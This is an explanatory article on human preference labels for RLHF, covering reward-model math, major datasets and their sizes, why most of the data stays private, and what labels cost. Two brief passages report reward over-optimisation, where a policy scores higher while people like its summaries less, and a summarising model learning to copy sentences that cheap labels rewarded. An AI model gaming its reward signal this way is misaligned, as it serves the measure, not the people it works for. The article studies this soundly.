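# How human labelling limits the supply of preference data for training AI models

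## What is preference data, and why does training need it?

Preference data is a record of people's choices between an AI model's answers. A person, called a labeller, reads a prompt (a question or an instruction) and two or more answers from a model, then marks the best one. Each recorded choice is called a preference label, or comparison. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people choose.

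Language models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To train for helpfulness, a developer needs some way to measure it. The rules of chess provide a measure of success, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats preference labels as a substitute for that formula, since people can pick the better of two answers without it.

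### From a choice to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI worked with about 40 contractors to train the company's model GPT-3. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that labellers would probably prefer.

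Reinforcement learning came last. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Labellers who then compared the results preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

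The policy's score also includes a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of the model it started from, because a reward model is only reliable on answers similar to the ones labellers compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) weakened this penalty step by step and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Quality rose, then fell while the predicted score stayed high, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

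### One comparison in numbers

A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects a labeller's choice to the reward model's score. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning. To fit the reward model, researchers minimise a loss, a number that says how badly the predictions missed:

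$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

averaged over all the labels.

Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives instructions and answer B recommends a dry cleaner. The half-trained reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The push on the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so it is stronger when the labeller picks B (0.73) than when the labeller picks A (0.27). If the labeller picked A and the gap widens to 1.2, the probability of A rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.26. Disagreement between labellers limits how far the gap widens.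 If three in four prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, about 1.1, which gives A a probability of exactly 75%.

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a reward model whose scores on one standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A score from this model means something only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The labels are relative too, and Lambert notes that a "chosen" answer may be wrong if the alternative was worse.

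In RLHF, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for every answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest that ranks whole chatbots by people's votes. There, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches each. The reward model gets round the shortage by computing each score from the answer's text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other answers with similar features. The paper also shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is not the only option, since any method that puts answers in the right order would work. The formula is still in ordinary use, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) fits its reward models with it. Some developers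 skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the labels, but they need the labels just as much.

### Why comparisons?

Labellers write example answers in the first step of RLHF, but telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a model trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on comparisons of summaries, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the original dataset. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary Reddit users wrote those reference summaries, and the team could not afford to commission an equal quantity of careful demonstrations for comparison.

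Labellers can also score each answer out of ten. In principle, a score carries more information than a choice between two answers, which holds at most one bit. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up, partly because good labellers used the scale differently. Many scores also bunched around values like 7 and 8, so a careless labeller could pass quality checks by guessing in that range. Worse, the scores drifted as the model improved and labellers got used to better answers. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because labellers don't have to keep to a fixed standard from one day to the next.

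The way labellers are asked for their preferences changes the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings for answers shown singly and in pairs, and found that the two sets disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Yet when the same team trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers, the best of each kind scored almost the same on a standard test (93.0 and 92.7). The main advantage of comparisons is therefore that they are easier for people to give consistently and easier to check. With carefully managed labellers, ratings seem to train a reward model about as well.

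Researchers can collect more preference data each time a labeller reads a prompt. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four answers at a time, so they read the prompt once and chose among four. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, though, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent labels.

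### The reward model as a way to save labels

In RLHF, humans don't score most of what the policy produces. The reward model was meant from the beginning to make that unnecessary. Research on learning from preferences goes back at least to 2011, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought it to modern neural networks. They were training simulated robots and players of Atari video games, which need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Paying a person to watch all of it and assign rewards would have been far too expensive.

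So the team had people judge a small sample and trained a reward model to judge the rest. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pressed a key to pick the better one, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Using short clips also saved time per comparison. Compared with earlier experiments in which people judged whole runs, the team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

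With 700 labels per task, the simulated robots came close to the performance of systems trained on the true reward, the exact formula that the method was meant to do without. On the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 labels each, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some games and fell well short on others. In Qbert, it never cleared the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the best-known demonstration, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. That task had no true reward to compare with, and a formula for a backflip would have been hard to write.

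Christiano and colleagues put the overall reduction in human interaction at roughly three orders of magnitude, but that figure is loose. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, the equivalent of 2 million clips, and the contractors saw about 11,000 of them. Measured by footage watched, the reduction is closer to two hundredfold, which still cuts half a year's work to an afternoon's.

A footnote in the same work gives the cost of both inputs. A day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU) cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. From this the team concluded that further reductions in labelling were already bringing diminishing returns. The figures support that conclusion, since halving the labels would have cut the $61 total by $18, and eliminating them would still have left the $25 for computing. But the conclusion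 depends on the price of a label, which was low because a minimum-wage worker with a few minutes' instruction could judge a pair of clips in about four seconds.

### From clips to texts

To judge a summary or an essay, a labeller has to read all of it, and usually the source as well, rather than watch a two-second clip. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that, for all but the shortest clips, judging time rose roughly in line with clip length. Moving from clips to text made each judgement take much longer.

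Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human preferences in 2019. For a simple matter of style, such as continuing a story cheerfully, 5,000 comparisons were enough. For summaries they collected 60,000, but the judgements were inconsistent. When two of the researchers each chose the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. When at least one of the two judges was a hired labeller, agreement was between 38% and 46%. The trained model learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries, probably because copying is quick to check, so the labels were cheap enough to collect in bulk but a poor measure of summary quality.

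The reward model also supported less training per label than in the earlier Atari experiments. Ziegler's policy trained on 2 million answers for 60,000 labels, or about 33 answers per label, while the Atari systems trained on the equivalent of about 360 clips per label.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by putting more time into each judgement. They trained labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and had them write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). The training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, or minutes per label, compared with seconds for the clips. Computing also grew, to about 320 GPU-days for the larger model, so the balance between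 labour and computing did not clearly shift from 2017. But labelling had grown from a five-hour task into one that required recruiting, training and supervising a workforce.

Slower labels also made their timing a practical problem, and the field has names for the options:

- **Offline collection** gathers all the labels before reinforcement learning begins, on answers from the starting model.
- **Batched collection** alternates between a round of labelling and a round of training, with each new round of labels covering the latest model's answers.
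- **Online collection** gathers labels continuously while the model changes; Asghari and colleagues, for example, update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts.

Usage varies, and Stiennon and colleagues call their batched procedure "offline". The related term "on-policy data" in this field means labels on answers from the model being trained or a close predecessor. Christiano and colleagues collected labels online and found that using only labels from the start of training gave poor results. Ziegler and colleagues also began online, but found this hard to debug and harder to supervise, and recommended collecting in batches. Most existing systems still collect labels offline, the simplest approach, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

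## How much human preference data exists?

The main published datasets contain about 700,000 human comparisons of AI answers. Meta collected twice that number for a single model, Llama 2, and kept them private. Both totals are rough because nobody keeps a register of preference data and researchers count their labels in different ways. Much of the data that large AI companies buy probably never appears in a paper.

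### The known datasets

OpenAI's early preference datasets for text were fairly small, with tens of thousands of labels or rankings each. Ouyang and colleagues used the 2022 dataset to train InstructGPT, their version of GPT-3.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected labels on open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. At one early stage, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data.

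*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers also wrote the assistant's side of the conversations, so these ratings are only loosely comparable to preference labels on a model's answers.

Meta's collection for Llama 2 is the largest in the table below. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. They made 1,418,091 of these comparisons, in weekly batches.

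Later public projects tried to choose annotators better and collect labels more carefully. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded 1,500 people talking to AI models, often about controversial subjects, and scoring the answers. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data. The chip company NVIDIA had several people judge each pair in its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues added annotators with science degrees, programming experience or fluency in particular languages for its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

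The two largest recent public preference datasets come from Meta and the French government. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 choices by paid annotators in five countries. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

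| Dataset | Year | Size | Who gave the labels | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 5,000 choices for a style task, 60,000 for summaries, each the best of four | Scale AI contractors | Partly |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 pairs | Contractors from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Yes |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | 33,207 prompts, with 4 to 9 answers ranked for each | About 40 contractors | No |
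| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 2022 | About 162,000 pairs | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Yes |
| OpenAssistant (Kilcher and colleagues) | 2023 | 461,292 ratings | Over 13,500 volunteers | Yes |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 pairs | Paid annotators | No |
| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 exchanges, with 68,371 scored answers | 1,500 paid participants | Yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 2024 | 7,118 pairs | Scale AI contractors, usually 3 to 5 per pair | Yes |
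| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 contractors, 3 to 5 per pair | Yes |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 2025 | 233,319 choices, each the best of four | 3,603 paid annotators | Yes |
| compar:IA (Termignon and colleagues) | 2024–26 | Over 250,000 votes | Unpaid visitors | Yes, with limits on use |

The 700,000 figure is the sum of the public rows, excluding OpenAssistant's ratings and the partly released labels from 2019. The uncertain entry is compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed its July 2026 release and found 137,293 votes in French that picked a clear winner. The public total is about 670,000 if only those compar:IA votes are counted, and about 785,000 if all 250,000 are. Neither total includes the votes on Chatbot Arena, most of which are not public.

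### Why the counts are hard to compare

A "comparison" can mean quite different amounts of human work. InstructGPT's dataset has 33,207 rankings. If labellers had ranked four answers every time, each ranking would contain six pairs, for a total of 199,242. With nine answers each, the total would be 1,195,452. The dataset is therefore about one-fortieth the size of Llama 2's when counted in rankings, but could be nearly as large when counted in pairs. Community Alignment's 233,319 choices likewise become about 700,000 pairs with no extra labelling, because someone who picks the best of four answers has preferred it to three others.

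The number of pairs can also understate how many judgements people made. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA asked three to five people to judge each of roughly 10,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues then dropped the tenth of pairs on which people disagreed most, and about another fifth that had no clear winner. Producing the remaining 7,118 pairs took 30,000 to 50,000 individual judgements. The 2019 summarising labels, by contrast, include repeats. Five different labellers answered each of 5% of the questions, so the 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 questions.

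Some researchers deliberately have several people label the same item. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses 31,250 human labels on just 50 prompts, made up of 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons. Collecting many labels per prompt is a good way to learn how much people disagree about a poem or a piece of advice, but it covers the range of things people ask poorly.

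Datasets of conversations are also hard to compare by size, because one conversation can contain several judgments. Anthropic's workers made about four comparisons per conversation, so their 162,000 comparisons come from only about 40,000 conversations. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation is about as long, but annotators judged only the last answer. PRISM's size can be correctly given as 8,011 conversations, 27,172 exchanges or 68,371 scored answers.

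Papers report different sizes for the same dataset. Anthropic's own figures for its helpful and harmless data add up to 162,000, while *Llama 2* lists 166,353 and Zhang and colleagues list 169,352. *HelpSteer* (2023) lists 337,700 conversations, apparently because it counts the chosen and rejected versions separately. Counts for the summary data from Stiennon and colleagues vary even more, from 64,832 comparisons in their own paper to 92,000 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) and 176,625 in *Llama 2*. OpenAI released evaluation data alongside the training comparisons, which may explain part of the gap.

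Larger totals in the literature usually include other kinds of data. *Llama 2* lists a total of 2.9 million comparisons, but more than a million of them come from votes on the Stack Exchange forums. Other popular preference datasets record choices made by an AI model. Some are compilations, such as Preference 700K, which pools eight existing sources according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Adding it to the table would probably count some labels twice.

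The fairest unit is probably one occasion on which a person read some answers and judged them. Few papers report it directly.

### Preference data beside pretraining data

Llama 2 allows a comparison within one model. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The average example in Meta's preference data, meaning a conversation with one of the two candidate answers, was 798.5 tokens long. The other answer adds about 234.1. The whole collection therefore comes to

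$$1{,}418{,}091 \times (798.5 + 234.1) \approx 1.46 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or about 1.1 billion words. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, or 1.5 trillion words, which is nearly 1,400 times as much. Put another way, the model read about a million words of ordinary text, roughly ten novels, for every preference label.

A generous estimate of the total stock doesn't change this much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* mentions a closed collection of 2.4 million pairs behind the reward models of InternLM2, a Chinese model series. If people labelled all of them, adding Llama 2's pairs, the public datasets, and InstructGPT's maximum of 1.2 million pairs would bring the total to about 5.7 million. At the average length of Llama 2's pairs, they would contain 5.9 billion tokens, equal to 0.3% of the tokens used to pretrain Llama 2.

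Even these figures overstate the human contribution, because models wrote most of the text. Meta's annotators wrote prompts, chose between two answers, and rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. Each judgement therefore had eight possible values, or three bits of data. All 1.4 million judgements would fit in about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo.

Preference data has a narrower job than pretraining data, so its smaller size doesn't mean that developers have a thousand times too few labels. Pretraining has to teach a model language and a great deal about the world, which half a megabyte of choices could never do. Preference labels only steer a model that already has those abilities, and 5,000 were enough for the style task in the table. The size of a preference dataset is also a weak guide to its usefulness. Wang and colleagues report earlier tests in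 which reward models trained on Anthropic's data scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The same base model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings of roughly 10,000 pairs of answers scored above 80%.

People wrote the pretraining text for their own reasons, and a developer can copy billions of words of it. But someone has to make each preference label specially, so a developer who wants twice as many labels needs roughly twice the human time.

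### Why most of it is private

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A model is usually called open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not the 1.4 million comparisons that shaped its behaviour.

NVIDIA comes closest to publishing a complete record of the human feedback behind a model. Wang and colleagues released their labels and annotator instructions, but the labels cover answers from 17 models, most of them from other companies, and don't include all the human feedback behind any one model. Community Alignment and compar:IA are larger, but they are also general datasets that aren't tied to a particular model.

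Contracts are one obstacle to publishing preference data. Most developers buy labels from companies that recruit and manage the workers, and Lambert notes that the default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Buyers can presumably negotiate, since NVIDIA used Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, and released the data for commercial use. But a developer has to want this before it signs, and it has a commercial reason not to, because labels that improve its product are worth less once competitors have them too. Kilcher and colleagues said they built OpenAssistant partly because such data tends to be kept proprietary. Termignon and colleagues add that this practice shuts out smaller companies, universities and public bodies.

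Preference data also contains prompts and answers that its collectors may not be free to publish. About 80% of InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had been told that the company might train on their data but had not thereby agreed to its publication. The French compar:IA team removes any conversation that seems to contain personal information, about 5% of the total. Answers can carry restrictions too. NVIDIA needed an agreement with the French company Mistral to release the output of two Mistral models. Anyone can study the compar:IA data, but the answers from proprietary models can't be used for training.

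Companies have continued to collect preference data privately. In 2025 Wang and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest AI models and could have used those instead. The number of labels these companies hold is unknown, and the table is little help in estimating it, because its largest entry is a three-year-old figure that Meta chose to disclose.

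### Languages, people and subjects

The older collections are mostly in English, which accounts for all of Anthropic's comparisons, 99% of PRISM's and about 96% of InstructGPT's data. OpenAssistant includes 35 languages, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as mostly English and Spanish. Their own dataset, which includes Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, is 66% non-English, and compar:IA is 89% French.

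Preference data is much scarcer in languages other than English. HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,063 comparisons across 13 such languages. Nearly a third are in Chinese, while only about 170 are in Indonesian, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. There are none in Arabic, Bengali or any African language. The dataset also doesn't include tasks that combine skills, such as programming questions asked in Korean.

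Annotators can be similarly concentrated even when they come from many countries. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference came from 77 countries and regions, but for general questions 85% were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Neither group was chosen to represent the people who would use the models. PRISM and Community Alignment made more effort to be representative, though even in Community Alignment the subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity covers 2,215 people in five countries.

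NVIDIA deliberately left some subjects out of its data. Its annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, including questions from people who felt depressed, as well as tasks that needed internet access, work with files, or an answer of more than 2,000 words. Those rules make sense for a company publishing data, but they exclude many of the cases where a bad answer does most harm, along with much of the longer work that people now give to AI agents. The French site does have about 26,000 prompts on health and medicine, but its voters are members of the public, who may not notice a dangerous mistake in a confident answer.

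A labeller can only choose from the answers the models offer, so gaps in those answers are the least visible. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using answers written to reflect different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. The models' answers in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

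The team also tested whether this affected training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had an AI judge stand in for people with particular values and choose the answer that better fitted those values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers barely moved towards the values, winning about half of their comparisons with the same models before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers won around 70 to 90%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the same AI judge supplied the labels and marked the results, but it did so for both sets of answers. More labels on the original answers would probably not have made up the difference.

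## What does a human preference label cost?

In 2026 a preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10, according to Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. The labels that trained simulated robots in 2017 cost less than a cent each. A label can cost more than $100 when only a professional can judge the work. Most of this spread comes from how long a comparison takes and the labeller's hourly pay.

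### The formula

A developer pays for more than the minutes a labeller spends on a useful comparison. The bill also covers the vendor that finds and manages the labellers, their training, checks on their work, second opinions, and labels that the developer later throws away. Put together:

$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{t \times w \times k \times (1 + h)}{1 - d}$$

Here *t* is the time per comparison in hours, *w* is hourly pay, *k* is the number of people who judge each pair, *h* is overhead as a fraction of pay, and *d* is the fraction of labels discarded.

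Suppose a labeller earning $20 an hour takes five minutes to label each pair. The pay comes to $1.67 per label, and an overhead of 50% raises that to $2.50. If the developer discards 20% of the labels, each usable label costs $2.50 / 0.8, or about $3.13. A set of 100,000 usable labels then costs $312,500.

If each comparison takes a full hour from an expert who earns $90 an hour, a label costs about $169 with the same overhead and discard rate. At that rate, 100,000 labels cost about $16.9 million, 54 times as much as in the previous example. The longer comparison raises the cost by a factor of 12 and the higher pay raises it by a factor of 4.5, so time matters more than wages here.

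These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any actual contract. The table keeps the overhead and discards fixed and varies the other two.

| Hourly pay | 1 minute per comparison | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.47 | $2.34 | $28 |
| $20 | $0.63 | $3.13 | $38 |
| $90 | $2.81 | $14.06 | $169 |
| $400 | $12.50 | $62.50 | $750 |

### How realistic are the inputs?

Five minutes per comparison is plausible for ordinary chat. The average comparison in Meta's Llama 2 data has about 770 words, including both answers. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs just over three minutes to read it, before deciding which answer is better. Thousands of hours went into the 65,000 summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, which is also consistent with this estimate. A total of 2,000 hours would be a little under two minutes per comparison, and 5,400 hours would be about five.

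The overhead is harder to estimate because vendors seldom disclose their margins. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, reports that Mercor kept roughly 30% of the $500 a week its first client paid for a software developer. Mercor was then a small recruiting business and is now one of the largest suppliers of expert labour to AI companies. A labelling vendor that kept the same share would pay its workers $70 of every $100, so its cut would equal about 43% of their pay. An overhead of 50% would then leave only about 7% of pay for anything else.

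Stiennon and colleagues also paid new labellers to train on a shared set of summaries, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool, so the team could compare labellers. The researchers also held office hours, made video calls to talk through disagreements, and did some of the labelling themselves. If 15% of paid work goes on these duplicate questions and the vendor keeps 30% of the fee, the overhead is 68% and the five-minute label costs $3.50.

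A developer also needs its own staff to manage this work. Data operations managers, who arrange labelling contracts inside AI companies, earn more than $300,000 a year, according to Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*. At $300,000, one manager spending the whole year on a single set of 100,000 labels would add $3 to the cost of each. That would nearly double the price of the cheap labels but add less than 2% to the price of the expert ones.

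Extra opinions on the same pair can cost more than any of this. In the summary project, taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually bought one opinion per pair, because the same money could buy single opinions on three different pairs. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA bought several opinions on every pair. If each judgement cost $2.50, each usable pair would have cost between $10.50 and $17.60, including the cost of the pairs NVIDIA dropped.

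Buyers have more control over discards than over any other input. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes buyers throwing out a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still refining the instructions, and suggests that millions of dollars' worth of purchased labels probably never reach a final model. If half the labels are discarded, the $3.13 label costs $5. Some of this waste may be unnecessary. Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the labels that people were least sure of, and then the labellers who agreed least with others. Neither helped, and filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Their labellers were carefully selected, though, so a buyer with less reliable labellers might get a different result.

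### What developers report spending

Lambert's range is consistent with the formula. At $20 an hour, with the same overhead and discards, each minute of judging costs about 63 cents, so $1 pays for 1.6 minutes and $10 for 16, which is enough for most comparisons of chatbot answers. At $90 an hour, $10 pays for less than four minutes. The range therefore fits ordinary labellers, or experts making quick decisions, but an hour of expert checking costs far more.

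Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. That would buy 160,000 of the five-minute labels, close to the size of Anthropic's whole 2022 dataset, or fewer than 3,000 of the hour-long ones.

Figures for a company's total spending on labels are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI broke down spending at three AI companies, but none of the breakdowns lists human data separately. In the first nine months of 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development and $86 million on everything other than computing and staff. Its competitor Z.ai spent $183 million on the former and $48 million on the latter in the first half of the year. The $86 million and $48 million presumably include purchased labels along with marketing, offices and other costs, so they are rough upper limits on what each company spent on labels, and the true amounts are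 probably much lower.

Epoch AI relies on press reports that put Anthropic's cost of training models at $4.1 billion in 2025. Staff and all other costs apart from computing came to about $2.9 billion, a category too broad to show much about labelling. According to a leaked financial statement discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

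Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Reboot. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star. That would be about $1.5 billion a year if it paid that much every day. Both companies' figures cover all their customers and every kind of human data, including example answers and the grading criteria that experts write, so preference labels account for only part of them. Even in total, Mercor's contractor pay for a year would be a little over a third of what Anthropic alone spent on training models in 2025.

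Whether labels are expensive therefore depends on the buyer. The 100,000 expert labels, at $16.9 million, would have added 0.4% to Anthropic's 2025 training costs but equalled 12% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in nine months. Few university groups could afford even the $312,500 set.

Price starts to limit even the largest companies when they want as many expert labels as they once bought from ordinary workers. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $4.4 million at $3.13 each and $239 million at $169 each. The higher figure is more than either Chinese company spent on research computing in the periods that Epoch AI covers.

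### Why the price rises as models improve

Lambert describes the cost of human labour as roughly constant while AI gets cheaper. That may be true of an hour of a given person's time, but a better model's answers take longer to judge, and fewer people can judge them.

Length alone adds a lot to the cost of a label. Two answers of 2,000 words each take nearly 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. With the $20 labeller, the label costs over $10, even if the labeller decides as soon as they finish reading. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also produce spreadsheets, code and designs, and a labeller may have to open files and redo calculations to find out which version is right.

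The best measurement of this comes from *GDPval*, an OpenAI evaluation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or spreadsheet from source files, from professionals in 44 occupations and gave them to seven AI models. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the results with a human expert's version, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The 2017 labellers, who judged pairs of short video clips, took about four seconds per pair.

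Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each of three attempts at 220 tasks, a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison and $90 an hour, assessing one model would take about a year of full-time work and cost $178,000 in pay. The real total may be lower, since graders sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work together. The study tested models rather than training them, but a preference label on the same work would need the same reading and checking. Patwardhan and colleagues list the cost of expert graders as a limitation.

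Comparing this work still takes much less time than doing it. The tasks took professionals an average of seven hours, and some took several weeks. If comparing always took a seventh as long as doing the work, a judge would need more than 11 hours to compare two versions of a two-week project, and the label would cost about $1,900. That extrapolation is crude, because a judge might spot a fatal error in ten minutes or might need to rebuild most of the analysis to find it.

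Few people are qualified to make such comparisons. OpenAI required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. A smaller pool of judges raises *w*, because these people have other well-paid work, and *h*, because somebody has to find and vet them.

Labellers who spend longer on each judgement and are paid more don't necessarily agree more often. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about the same as the labellers who compared summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 (72%). Choosing between answers from a single well-trained model can be particularly hard. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, even the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on pairs of summaries from the same trained policy, against 80% on the easiest pairs. Agreement rose to about 95% on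 pairs that they had discussed with each other. So the researchers could get reliable labels on hard pairs, but only by spending more time on each one.

Better models make only some labels more expensive. When a model improves at accounting, it doesn't get harder to say which of two birthday messages is warmer. Lambert notes that AI-generated data tends to replace human data wherever models are more reliable than people, while humans remain essential at the limits of what models can do. If developers stop buying easy comparisons from people, the average price of a human label rises even if no individual task becomes more expensive.

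### The labour market in 2026

Pay for this work varies widely. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes data workers who normally receive A$6 a day or less. The median was US$15 an hour among 160 data workers in the United States surveyed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint project of the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity.

Specialists earn far more. In January, Mercor's listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and the company claimed an average of $86 (Fortune, 2026). By October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). A month later, platforms were still offering professionals $100 an hour or more (Malone, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, 2026). A few people make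 $1,000 an hour (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). Most of these jobs involve several kinds of task, so the rates apply to training work in general, not only to comparisons.

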